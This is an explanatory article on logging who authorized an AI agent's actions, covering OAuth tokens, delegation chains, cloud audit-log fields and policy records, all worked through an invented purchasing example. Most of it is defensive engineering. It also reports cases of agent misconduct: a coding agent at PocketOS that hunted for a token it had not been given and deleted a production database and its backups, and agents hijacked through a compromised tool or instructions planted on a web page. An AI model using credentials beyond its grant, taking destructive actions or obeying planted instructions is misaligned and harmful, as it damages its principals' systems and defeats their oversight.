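# Recording Who Authorized an AI Agent's Actions: Principals, Permissions, Approvals and Delegation Chains

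## The four questions an authorization record must answer

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do next and then does it in other systems, for example by calling a service, editing a file or placing an order. It acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. It often delegates parts of the job to other agents, called subagents, which it starts or instructs. Engineers have long kept software logs, mostly to find out what happened and when. An authorization record is a log entry that shows who granted authority, approved its use, passed it on or withdrew it. Good authorization records let a later reviewer, such as an accountant or a court, answer four questions about any step an agent took.

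1. For whom did the agent act?
2. What did it have permission to do at that moment?
3. Which human, if any, approved the step?
4. Through which agents did authority reach the one that acted?

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, has a longer version of the list. It separates the agent that planned an action from the agent that executed it, and adds the tool and the constraints in force. Neither list includes the agent's reasons. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes logging delegated work so that an investigator can trace each action to the delegation behind it, whether or not the principal intended the action. The proposal leaves open the separate problem of determining whether a malicious document steered the agent into the action.

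### A purchase at Harbor Ltd

Take an invented company, Harbor Ltd, on one morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dana, an employee, asks a purchasing agent to reorder pump seals for at most €2,000. |
| 10:02 | The purchasing agent hands the supplier search to subagent S and the ordering to subagent T. |
| 10:07 | Omar, Dana's manager, approves an order of €1,850 from the supplier North. T gains permission to place orders up to €2,000 until 10:30. |
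| 10:12 | T places an order for €1,930 with another supplier, East. |

In East's log, the only description of the buyer is "Harbor Ltd API client". (An API, or application programming interface, is the entrance through which one program calls another.)

The order passes on the second question, permission, because it was under Dana's ceiling and T was allowed to place orders of that size for another eighteen minutes. It fails on the third, approval, because Omar had approved a different order, which was from another supplier and cost €80 less.

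A log of actions can't settle whether the order was proper, and more detail about the actions wouldn't help much. The only action was the order itself, at 10:12. The facts that make it proper or improper date from 10:00, 10:02 and 10:07, when Dana, the purchasing agent and Omar did nothing in East's systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass the identity checks but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorized. The gap can occur even when every agent in the chain has a valid identity, if nobody preserved the connection between the last call and the first request.

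Fraud makes the problem worse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent rather like Harbor's. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company is slow to notice. Every line in such a log could be accurate even though an attacker directed the actions.

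Entries as thin as East's are probably common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program presents to a service, and it works for anyone who has a copy. People also lend agents their own passwords, which *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as common. This is impersonation, since the agent appears to the service as the user. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that no later log can then distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own identity with authority from someone else, and both are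 visible.

### Authentication, authorization and OAuth

Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection, and authorization determines what that party may do. East's line records an authentication and very little else.

OAuth 2.0, which predates AI agents by years, is the usual standard for authorization between programs. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with giving a third-party application one's password. The application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application. OAuth instead gives the application its own credential. It is also the primary method of authorizing agents in the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of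 Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose Dana has a user account with East, and Harbor's purchasing software wants to order through it. Hardt's flow then has roughly five steps.

1. The software, which OAuth terms the client, asks for access. Normally it sends Dana to East's authorization server, the system that checks such requests and issues tokens.
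2. Dana signs in there and agrees. The client receives a grant, a credential that stands for Dana's agreement.
3. The client proves its own identity to the authorization server and hands over the grant.
4. The server checks both and issues an access token, a short-lived credential for particular operations.
5. The client shows the token to East's ordering service, which checks it and takes the order.

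Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined as a set of claims. A claim is one named statement, such as who the token's subject is or when it expires. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, fixed which claims an access token in this format must contain. Decoded, Dana's might look like this:

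```
{
  "iss": "east-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "east-orders",
  "client_id": "harbor-purchasing",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "iat": 1793614020,
  "exp": 1793615400,
  "jti": "7f3a91c2"
}
```

The issuer (iss) is East's authorization server and the subject (sub) is Dana. The audience (aud) is the service the token is meant for, and the client_id identifies the program that requested it. The scope labels the permitted kind of operation, here creating orders. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970: the token was issued at 10:07 UTC on 2 November 2026 and expires at 10:30 the same morning. The last claim is a serial number. Before taking an order, East's service must confirm that the issuer is the expected one, that the service itself is the audience, that the signature is valid and that the token has not expired.

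Much of the Harbor example is missing, including the €2,000 limit, which a bare label like "orders.create" cannot express. Omar is also missing, and so is T, unless Harbor registered T as a client in its own right. An extension to OAuth adds a claim for the acting party.

The token can also omit Dana's name. OAuth's client credentials grant is for a program that acts on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement with the authorization server, and no user signs in. Under Bertocci's rules, the subject of the token should then be an identifier for the client application, so "dana" in the second line would become something like "harbor-api-client". That would fully explain East's log entry, because East would never have received Dana's name.

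### What a hash and a signature each prove

The token passes through the client before it reaches the ordering service, so East needs some assurance that nobody edited it on the way. The same concern applies to stored records, over a longer period.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If Harbor computes the hash of Omar's approval at 10:07 and the stored approval still matches it a month later, the text hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show who wrote the text, since anyone can compute one. It also can't reveal a change made by someone who can replace both the text and the hash.

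The signer computes a digital signature over the data with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly this data. The key used for Dana's token belongs to East's authorization server, so unless someone stole the key, the signature proves that the server issued a token with Dana as its subject. It does not prove that Dana was at the keyboard.

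Jones and colleagues also permit message authentication codes, which the sender and recipient create and check with the same secret key. A code exposes tampering by outsiders, but it is poor evidence in a dispute between the two parties because either could have produced it. This matters for non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having made a statement or given an authorization. Bertocci recommends public-key signatures for access tokens, but for the practical reason that services can obtain the checking key more easily.

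Log designers use both hashes and signatures to protect records. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edit breaks the links that follow. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only the signed level lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. A company that holds its entire unsigned chain can change an entry and recompute every hash that follows.

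### Tokens, logs and audits

An access token is meant to be checked at the moment of access. Dana's token stops working after 10:30, and East may not have kept a copy. A log is kept for later reading, but whoever runs the system decides what goes into it. East's service might receive all eight claims and store only one. The log's keeper may also be an interested party. *Five Primitives* objects to conventional logs because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record.

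Nian and colleagues define auditing as reconstructing behavior, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. An audit can fail because the log omits one small detail. In one of their examples, agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task, so an auditor can see that B acted last but nothing that happened before.

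They also prove that a log cannot show whether a machine-checkable rule was satisfied or violated if a field the rule depends on is absent from every relevant entry. The rule is then undecidable. Suppose Harbor requires a manager's approval before any order above €1,000. If its software never records approvals, the rule stays undecidable however many entries about orders the log contains. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means Harbor has to choose the fields before the agents start work, because an auditor cannot add them afterward.

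There is no official list of fields for an authorization record yet. OAuth and JSON Web Tokens are settled standards, but the work on agent records is mostly from 2026 and consists of research papers and general guidance. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on the central problem, which is how to ensure non-repudiation for agent actions and tie them back to human authorization. The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. In November, the page for the NCCoE project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses SI, for "super intelligence", in place of AI), still had the status "Soliciting Comments". It offered a summary of the responses but no finished practice guide.

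### What East's log line establishes

An investigator who has only East's entry for the €1,930 order is in this position:

| Question | From East's entry | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | Harbor Ltd, unless someone stole the credential | Dana, on Harbor's business |
| With what permission? | Enough for East to accept the order | Orders up to €2,000 until 10:30 |
| Approved by whom? | Unknown | Omar approved €1,850 from North; nobody approved this order |
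| Through which agents? | Unknown, including whether an agent took part | The purchasing agent, then T |

Even the first row doesn't identify the program if the credential was a shared API key. It shows only that some program had Harbor's key, and that could be T, S, an old stock-control script or a program on an intruder's laptop. The investigator also can't learn why T went to East. North may have run out of seals, or S may have read a supplier's page containing planted instructions. The credentials wouldn't reveal the planted instructions because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an agent hijacked this way still passes every cryptographic check.

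Harbor's logs would fill in a good deal if the investigator can match them to East's, but matching by time can pair an approval with the wrong order. Suppose Harbor's entry reads "approved, Omar, 10:07" and the only order nearby follows five minutes later. Omar did not approve that order, although the timing makes it look that way. A reference number shared by both companies would not expose the mistake, since the approval and the order belong to the same task. The terms Omar approved, €1,850 and North, would expose it, but Harbor has them only if its software stored them along with the fact that he said yes.

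## The principal: whom the agent acted for

East's log described the buyer of the €1,930 of seals as "Harbor Ltd API client". Harbor and East need to settle what the entry should name before anyone can improve it. Several people at Harbor have some connection to the order.

The principal is the person or organization whose authority the agent used. This test is stricter than asking whom the agent acted "on behalf of", which could mean anyone who benefits. T could order seals because Dana is authorized to spend Harbor's money on supplies, so within Harbor the principal is Dana. For East, which invoices the company, the principal is Harbor. A good record includes both answers, since both are correct.

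The test rules out some other parties. Suppose Dana was in a meeting at 10:00 and a colleague, Priya, typed the request for her.

| Party | At Harbor | Connection to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Person who typed the instruction | Priya | Passed on Dana's request |
| Operator | The IT department | Deployed the agent and keeps it running |
| Sponsor | Lena, head of purchasing | Decides whether Harbor still needs the agent |
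| Vendor | A software company | Wrote the agent and sold it to Harbor |

Priya has no purchasing authority, so her typing added none. The others made the order possible without lending the agent any right to spend.

The sponsor is the easiest to mistake for the principal, because the sponsor's name is often the only human name attached to an agent. Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own entries in a company's directory, requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity. Microsoft defines the sponsor as a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep the agent. An owner is a technical administrator, and can be another program. Sponsors can disable an agent, but this power is not evidence that the agent acts for them. The sponsor may not have been chosen deliberately, either. If an employee creates an agent through an application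 and specifies no sponsor, Entra normally gives that employee the role.

The word "principal" also has a different meaning in many logs. CloudTrail is the log service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, its principalId field identifies whatever made the call, which may well be a program. In Microsoft's directory, a "service principal" is an account for an application. An auditor who searches for "principal" will therefore often find the agent rather than whoever it acted for.

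### One call, two log lines

Suppose Dana has her own account with East. She could lend T her password, which is impersonation, or T could present a token that names both of them, which is delegation. East's log lines for the same order might then be:

```
10:12  orders.create  EUR 1930  user=dana
10:12  orders.create  EUR 1930  user=dana  actor=harbor-agent-T
```

The top line, from impersonation, is exactly what East would have written if Dana had placed the order herself.

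The fullest case for switching to delegation is in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. The paper argues that an agent should prove what authority it has received while remaining distinguishable from the user. Part of the argument is that a button click is a clear grant of intent that an auditor can check, whereas an agent may have to work out from a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a voice message, both what the user wants and how much authority the request conveys. Under impersonation, "user=dana" could mean that Dana chose East or that T misread an invoice.

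An agent also needs a durable identity of its own when its task outlasts credentials tied to one user's session. South's example is an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee with hardware, an HR record and benefits. South concedes that a thief who steals a durable identity can misuse it across many systems until someone removes it from all of them.

The proposed remedy uses OAuth access tokens, which identify the user in the "sub" claim and the agent in another claim, such as "act" (for actor), which can also nest to list earlier agents. A gateway or similar checkpoint reads both identities and logs them. The log then shows who delegated authority and who used it, but not whether the delegator agreed to that particular use. South expects such logs to record "unambiguously" who authorized an action and which agent performed it, which is too strong on authorization. The €1,930 order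 would correctly carry Dana's name and T's, even though nobody had approved it.

Older services that expect a plain API key are also a problem. South suggests that a gateway can exchange a detailed agent token for such a key. The order goes through, but the gateway doesn't pass on either name. If Harbor worked this way, East's entry would still be "Harbor Ltd API client", and only Harbor's gateway log would record Dana and T. The problem is harder with agents that operate a web browser, because they click through pages made for people and bypass the checks on API calls. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's.

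South says many current systems have this accountability gap but gives no count. The Gravitee survey's figures on shared API keys are only indirect evidence of how often a company can trace an agent's action to a person. A company whose agents share one key may still log which employee started each task, while a company that gives every agent a separate identity may never record the employee.

### The software and the running copy

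The second log line lists "harbor-agent-T" as the actor. That could be the name of a program, of which Harbor may be running forty copies, or the name of the one running copy (called an instance) that placed the order.

The difference came up in November 2026 in San Francisco, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two working groups, one on OAuth and one on identities for software, examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers in a joint session. According to Flanagan, the field has not always been precise about whether an identifier belongs to a piece of software or to an instance of it.

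The imprecision goes back at least to Richer (2010), which proposed extra parameters to tell apart several copies of one client. In a later exchange on an IETF mailing list, one participant said that a "client" was a particular copy of a piece of code, and another replied that under the old practice every instance of the software had shared one client_id.

This matters more with agents because one platform may run many of them at once. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a platform registers a single client_id and runs a separate instance for each user session or task. The services it calls receive only the client_id, so if one instance misbehaves, a service can block it only by blocking the whole platform.

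McGuinness proposes a claim called agent_instance_id. A component called the attester, usually part of the agent platform itself, issues the identifier and has to meet several conditions:

- No two instances that it vouches for may share a value.
- The value stays the same for as long as the instance runs, even if the instance changes its cryptographic keys.
- The attester may not give the value to another instance while an audit might still need it.

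Optional claims describe the platform, the model and the computing environment. The model claim covers only the main model in the agent's configuration. It remains true even if an instance sends some of its work to other models, so a token that names a model does not establish which model chose East. The attester is usually the platform, so the identifier is only as reliable as the platform's own records.

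The proposal is one person's draft, not a standard, and it expires on 5 January 2027. It builds on an earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), which another draft has already replaced. In July the IETF declined a request for a session on the wider subject of tracing agents' delegations, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), but a session of that name took place in November.

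Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about a subagent that contacts it, and warns against assuming that everyone in a transaction needs every answer. Knowing which software is calling helps very little in deciding whether to allow the call. When T contacts East, East probably needs only proof that T's authority covers this order, the name of the company that will pay, and an identifier for this instance that East can block or quote in a complaint. East has no obvious use for T's model or the name of the agent that planned the purchase.

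South goes further, asking that the service at the end of a chain be able to verify the whole path of delegation back to the original user, not only the last subagent. Otherwise, T could present itself as Harbor's agent when nobody at Harbor had started it. But the service doesn't have to read every name on the path to verify it.

### What AWS and Microsoft write

CloudTrail has separate fields for the company and the person. accountId holds the AWS account behind the request, which usually belongs to a company. For people who sign in through AWS's central staff directory, onBehalfOf.userId holds an identifier for the individual. None of the fields AWS lists for a caller's identity is specifically for an AI agent. The invokedByDelegate field, whose name might suggest an agent, holds the account number of an outside product provider with temporary access.

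AWS marks some agent activity differently. It runs Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that let agents call its services with their owners' existing AWS credentials. AWS adds two markers to each request that comes through one of these servers, one set to "true" and one naming the server. AWS's workshop guide *CloudTrail* tells readers to look for the server's name in the log to separate agents' actions from people's. This approach falls somewhere between impersonation and delegation. An investigator can see that a call used Dana's credential and came through an MCP server, but the marker identifies the server, not the agent. An agent that used Dana's credentials from an ordinary command line wouldn't get the marker.

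If the user signed in through OAuth, AWS logs the client's identifier when the user authorizes the client, and later calls carry a reference to that sign-in session. An investigator can trace a call back to the sign-in, and from there to the user and the client software.

Microsoft has gone further in giving agents their own fields. Its directory logs have an agentType field, and Microsoft distinguishes an agent's blueprint, or template, from the agent identity, which it calls a specific running instance. Several agent identities can share a blueprint. This resembles the distinction between software and instance, but Microsoft's instance lasts longer than McGuinness's. In tests by Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary, an agent called Agent001 had the same identifier in different sessions on 7 and 8 May 2026, although it acted alone on the first day and for a user on the second.

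The email it sent on the second day left an unusually good record. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, had the agent send a message with the subject "Here is your invoice" on his behalf. The entry from Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, included these fields (the agent's identifier is shortened here):

```
"Operation": "Send"
"AgentId": "8cd0a10f-..."
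"UserId": "matt@ContosoCorp.onmicrosoft.com"
```

Both parties are visible in one entry, as South recommends. The sign-in log for the same token also included the agent and the user, but no field showed that one was acting for the other. Graeber had to infer this from a combination of values and from which log the entry was in. The block of fields describing the agent is identical in the entry for the email and in the entry from the day before, when the agent acted for no user. If an investigator copied only that block into a report, readers couldn't tell whether the agent had acted for a user.

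The entry for the action the agent took on its own was worse. Agent001 had added a new secret to another agent's blueprint, which can give an agent access it should not have. The audit log named Agent001, but in Graeber's copy the agentType field reads "notAgentic", the value that Microsoft reserves for identities that are not agents. The sign-in log had the correct type. Graeber suspected that the software was unfinished, since the product was still in public preview. Microsoft may have fixed the error since, but its documentation is inconsistent. On its page about log fields, Microsoft tells administrators to check agentType, but on a page of common questions it warns that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default. Until Microsoft clarifies this, a search for agents by type could miss some, so an empty result is weak evidence that no agent was involved.

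| | AWS CloudTrail | Entra sign-in log | Exchange entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | accountId | AADTenantId | OrganizationId |
| Person | onBehalfOf.userId, or sourceIdentity for shared roles | UserId | UserId |
| Agent's template | No dedicated field | Agent.parentAppId | AgentBlueprintId |
| Agent | No dedicated field; a marker names the MCP server | AppId | AgentId |
| Is delegation explicit? | The person is, the agent is not | No, the reader infers it | Both parties are in one entry |

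A user field doesn't always contain a person's name. Entra also lets a company give an agent its own user account so that the agent can use services built for people. Activity from these accounts can appear in the logs as ordinary user activity.

### Cases where the answer isn't obvious

Suppose Harbor runs several agents and an old stock script under one shared AWS role, a set of permissions that different callers can take on. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, written for the access-management company Teleport, Ellin (2026) describes the result, a log with something like "agentcore-bot" where the person's identity should be. The role shows only that the action was Harbor's. The sourceIdentity field identifies the original user and persists if one role takes on another, but an administrator has to set AWS up to require it. The value is also set per session, so if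 an agent served Dana and Omar through one session, both their requests would be logged under the same name.

No user is present when a scheduled agent runs. Say Dana set up a nightly check in March that reorders seals when stock is low. She is the principal only if the agent runs on permissions she delegated. If an administrator gave the agent its own permissions, it uses Harbor's authority, and Dana only wrote the instruction. The token records which case applies. In the IETF's summary of McGuinness's earlier draft, the instance appears in the "act" claim when a user has delegated to it and in "sub" when it acts for itself. Graeber's entries show the same contrast, with an empty UserId in one of the activity logs when the agent worked alone. An empty user field is therefore accurate for such a run, though Harbor would still want to store who created the schedule.

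Group chats are harder because the person asking and the person whose access the agent uses may differ. In South's example, a chief financial officer lets an agent answer questions in a company channel. The agent answers with the officer's permissions, so it could show everyone in the channel salary data that most of them aren't allowed to see. By the test of authority, the officer is the principal for that lookup, whoever typed the question. If the log recorded only the officer's name, it would identify the principal correctly, but readers could think the officer had asked. The log therefore needs one field for the user whose permissions the agent used and another for the author of the message that prompted the action. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way, and CloudTrail's onBehalfOf field records only one user.

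Suppose Dana leaves Harbor at the end of November, and in January an accountant asks about the order of 2 November. The principal is still Dana, but the accountant might look up the agent's current sponsor instead. If Dana had also been the sponsor, Entra would have passed that role to her manager, Omar. Microsoft warns that without a notification workflow, nobody is told about the transfer, while the agent keeps its permissions. Semperis, a security company, notes that an agent can also be left with a sponsor whose account is disabled, and that Entra's overview page doesn't flag this. The useful fields are the user identifier and date from the original entry. Harbor also has to keep a copy of the directory from that time, because an identifier like AWS's doesn't identify anyone by itself once the matching directory entry is gone.

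Whether the agent should still have been placing orders after Dana left depends on whose authority it was using. If she had delegated hers, her departure should have ended the delegation, and when the server issued the token would show whether it did. If the agent had its own permissions, the principal is Harbor and nothing is wrong with the orders.

An agent often acts for a firm and an employee at once, as in the order for seals, and a company field and a user field are enough to record this. But suppose Dana tells the same agent to buy her a pair of hiking boots from East and charge her own card. The record would still list Harbor as the company and Dana as the user, as it did for the seals. Yet Dana is the only principal for the boots, because the agent used her money and none of Harbor's authority to spend. Only the payment account distinguishes the two orders, and identity logs don't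 usually include it. Harbor would have to store it with the order or forbid private purchases through the agent. These fields don't settle what the principal owes if something goes wrong, which is a legal question.

### Proof of authority without a name

Flanagan argues that leaving out the principal's name can be good design, since a service can establish that an agent has the authority to do something without knowing who gave it. The privacy concern is that an agent's requests may reveal much more than ordinary browsing does. Visiting some airline websites reveals little about a traveler, but an agent might request a flight that suits the traveler's medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out. No company involved needs all of that information. A lasting identifier for the person would also let services link such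 requests across contexts.

South acknowledges the same tension and points to cryptographic methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, that could let an agent prove that it "is authorized to access medical data" without disclosing anything else. South considers fitting these methods into existing identity standards and regulation a significant unsolved problem.

For Harbor and East, something simpler might be enough. Harbor could send a fresh random reference with each order and keep a private table linking the references to employees. East would know that Harbor stood behind the order and could quote the reference in a complaint, but it couldn't build a history of Dana's purchases. In a dispute, though, East would have to rely on Harbor's table. Harbor could reduce that problem by also sending a hash of Dana's name combined with a secret random number. If Harbor later claimed that the buyer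 was Omar, the hash wouldn't match. Harbor could still refuse to reveal the name, or lose the table, so the two companies would need to agree in advance how long Harbor must keep the table and when it must open it.

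## The permission in force when the agent acted

When T placed its order at 10:12, Harbor had allowed it to order goods worth up to €2,000. T's token had the scope "orders.create", which specified no amount. Logs often merge these two facts and two others into a single field such as "authorized: yes", but an investigator needs all four separately.

| | In the Harbor example |
|---|---|
| Permission granted | Orders up to €2,000 until 10:30 |
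| Credential held | A token for "orders.create", valid until 10:30, with no limit on the amount |
| Permission used | One order of €1,930 from East |
| What Dana meant to allow | Pump seals for at most €2,000; nobody recorded whether she cared about the supplier |

An order for €5,000 would have exceeded the grant, but East would still have accepted it because the token contains no limit for East to check.

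An incident at the startup PocketOS in April 2026 illustrates this difference. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the company's coding agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in a test environment. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, and searched the codebase for a token until it found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token only to manage custom domain names, but Railway gave tokens of this kind blanket permissions. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page says the agent reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. Nobody had given the agent this token, and its creator never meant it to delete anything, but a log line recording a valid token and a permitted operation would still have been accurate.

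### The confused deputy

Long before AI agents, engineers knew that a permission could allow more than anyone intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there, but that directory also held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

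Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. The code was correct until somebody added the license. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and they could not give it one for the billing file unless they had one themselves.

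A log of file writes at Tymshare could have shown the problem only if each entry named the authority used for the write. Like the compiler there, agents often have access to more than one source of authority. The chief financial officer's agent in the group chat used the officer's access to answer other people's questions. If T can place orders on Dana's authority or on a standing permission from Harbor's stock system, the record of each order needs a field showing which one T used.

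A reviewer can also be misled by combining parts of different authorizations. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second approval covers the new version, but its owner then revokes it. A check for a live approval succeeds because of the first one, and a check for an approval of version 8 succeeds because of the second, but no single approval is both live and for version 8. The reviewer has to test all the conditions against the same approval.

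### From a scope to a policy

A scope string such as "orders.create" is the coarsest useful record, and it can't specify a price or a supplier. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, use a transfer of 45 euros to one named merchant as an example of a permission that scopes can't express. Their extension to OAuth, a proposed standard since 2023, adds an authorization_details field for such permissions.

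Suppose Harbor's purchasing agent asks the company's bank for permission to pay for the order Omar approved. With the standard's own field names, the request might contain:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "1850.00"
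    },
    "creditorName": "North"
  }
]
```

If T used the resulting token to pay East €1,930, the bank could refuse because both the amount and the payee are wrong. If the bank paid anyway, an investigator could prove that the payment exceeded what the token allowed.

Harbor should log what the bank granted as well as what the agent requested. The person giving consent may allow less than the client asked for, and the authorization server may add details, such as which accounts the person selected. The server must return the granted details with the token, but it may omit some values from the client's copy and filter the copy inside the token to suit the receiving service. Its own record is therefore likely to be the most complete. The client can later request a token with fewer rights without changing the grant, so the permission granted can be wider than the credential held, as well as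 narrower.

An investigator also has to interpret the details. If one object lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos", it grants all four combinations. Two separate objects could grant only reading contacts and writing photos. In some services, "write" includes "read". Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary sets of details, so the investigator needs the service's definitions from the day the agent acted. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), still a draft, would have servers publish those definitions in machine-readable form.

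A machine-readable policy goes further, since it states a rule that software can evaluate. Harbor's might be:

```
policy 7, in force from 1 October 2026
allow orders.create if
    total <= 2000 EUR
    and (total <= 1000 EUR
         or an approval names this supplier and this total)
```

With this policy and a full record of the order, an investigator can run the rule again. The €1,930 order fails the check because the policy permits an order only if it matches the approval, and Omar's approval named North and €1,850.

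The policy may still not be what the services enforce. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey, give the example of a user who lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The policy correctly names Alice and the summary, but the system turns it into a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service could check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as:

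α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives the effects those controls allow, α restates the effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition requires the controls to allow only what the policy permits. Harbor's controls violate it because East would accept an order for €5,000. Software can test the condition if the policy language is simple enough, the descriptions of effects are complete, and the agent cannot bypass the controls.

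| What the log contains | What an investigator can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope string | The token allowed T to create orders | Any limit on price or supplier |
| Authorization details | The amount and payee the token allowed | Whether Harbor's own rules allowed the payment |
| Policy version and the facts it was applied to | Whether the rule allowed this order | Whether the service enforced the rule, and whether the rule matched what Dana meant |

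### Logging a token without its secret

Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it until it expires, so a log full of live tokens would be worth stealing. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a design by executives of the identity company ChainIT, would keep a permanent record of each payment credential without the credential itself. The record has an identifier or hash, the issuer, the times of issue and expiry, and the result of the check. For T's token, Harbor could store something similar:

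```
"credential": {
  "iss": "east-login",
  "jti": "7f3a91c2",
  "sha256": "b41e09...",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": "2026-11-02T10:30:00Z"
}
```

The entry needs to record the issuer with the token identifier (jti), because two issuers could use the same identifier. The token's hash lets an investigator check whether a token found later, perhaps on an intruder's laptop, is the one T used. Storing the hash of a long signed token is safe, but an attacker could recover a short, guessable key from its hash by hashing likely values until one matched. The hash doesn't reveal what the token allowed, so the entry also has to include the scope or authorization details.

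An outsider can't use this entry to check the signature of East's authorization server. Harbor could fix that by archiving the full token after 10:30, when any service that checks expiry will refuse it. The archive would still need restricted access, since the token names Dana.

### Replaying the changes

The token entry describes one credential, but the permission behind it can change while the agent works. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) treats authorization as a state that changes over time. An auditing system would write an authorization transition record at each change, with the previous state, the new state, the trigger and the responsible actor. Triggers include a first grant, an approval during the task, a narrowing of scope, a revocation and an expiry. The proposal is an individual draft that expires in March 2027, and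 its field names are placeholders.

T would have two records:

| Time | Previous state | New state | Trigger | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | No ordering | Orders up to €2,000 until 10:30 | Approval | Omar |
| 10:30 | Orders up to €2,000 until 10:30 | No ordering | Expiry | None (automatic) |

Each record contains the complete new state, so a reviewer can find the state at time t from the latest record at or before t. Sorting the records by time and applying every transition from the initial state through t is still useful, because each record's previous state should match the new state in the record before it. A mismatch means that a record is missing, altered or out of order. This check can't detect that the last record is missing, because no later record depends on it.

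At 10:12, the latest transition was the one from 10:07, so T had permission for orders up to €2,000 and the order was within that limit. If T had ordered at 10:31 and nobody had recorded the expiry, the replay would give the wrong answer unless the reviewer noticed "until 10:30" in the state.

What an agent can do may change without anyone editing a permission, so the change is easy to leave out of the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments without any new code. The paper recommends fresh approval or a new scope in such cases. It also suggests marking agents as suspended or retired instead of deleting them, so that their records remain after a revocation.

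### A revocation at 10:10

Now suppose that one of Harbor's administrators withdraws T's permission to order at 10:10. The sequence gains a record:

| Time | Previous state | New state | Trigger | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Orders up to €2,000 until 10:30 | No ordering | Revocation | Administrator |

A replay for 10:12 now gives "no ordering", so T had no permission to place its order. But T's token hasn't expired, and East accepts the order. As API Evangelist (2026) explains, a token's signature doesn't show that the issuer still wants anyone to rely on it. If East checks only the signature and the claims, it will keep accepting T's orders until the token expires at 10:30.

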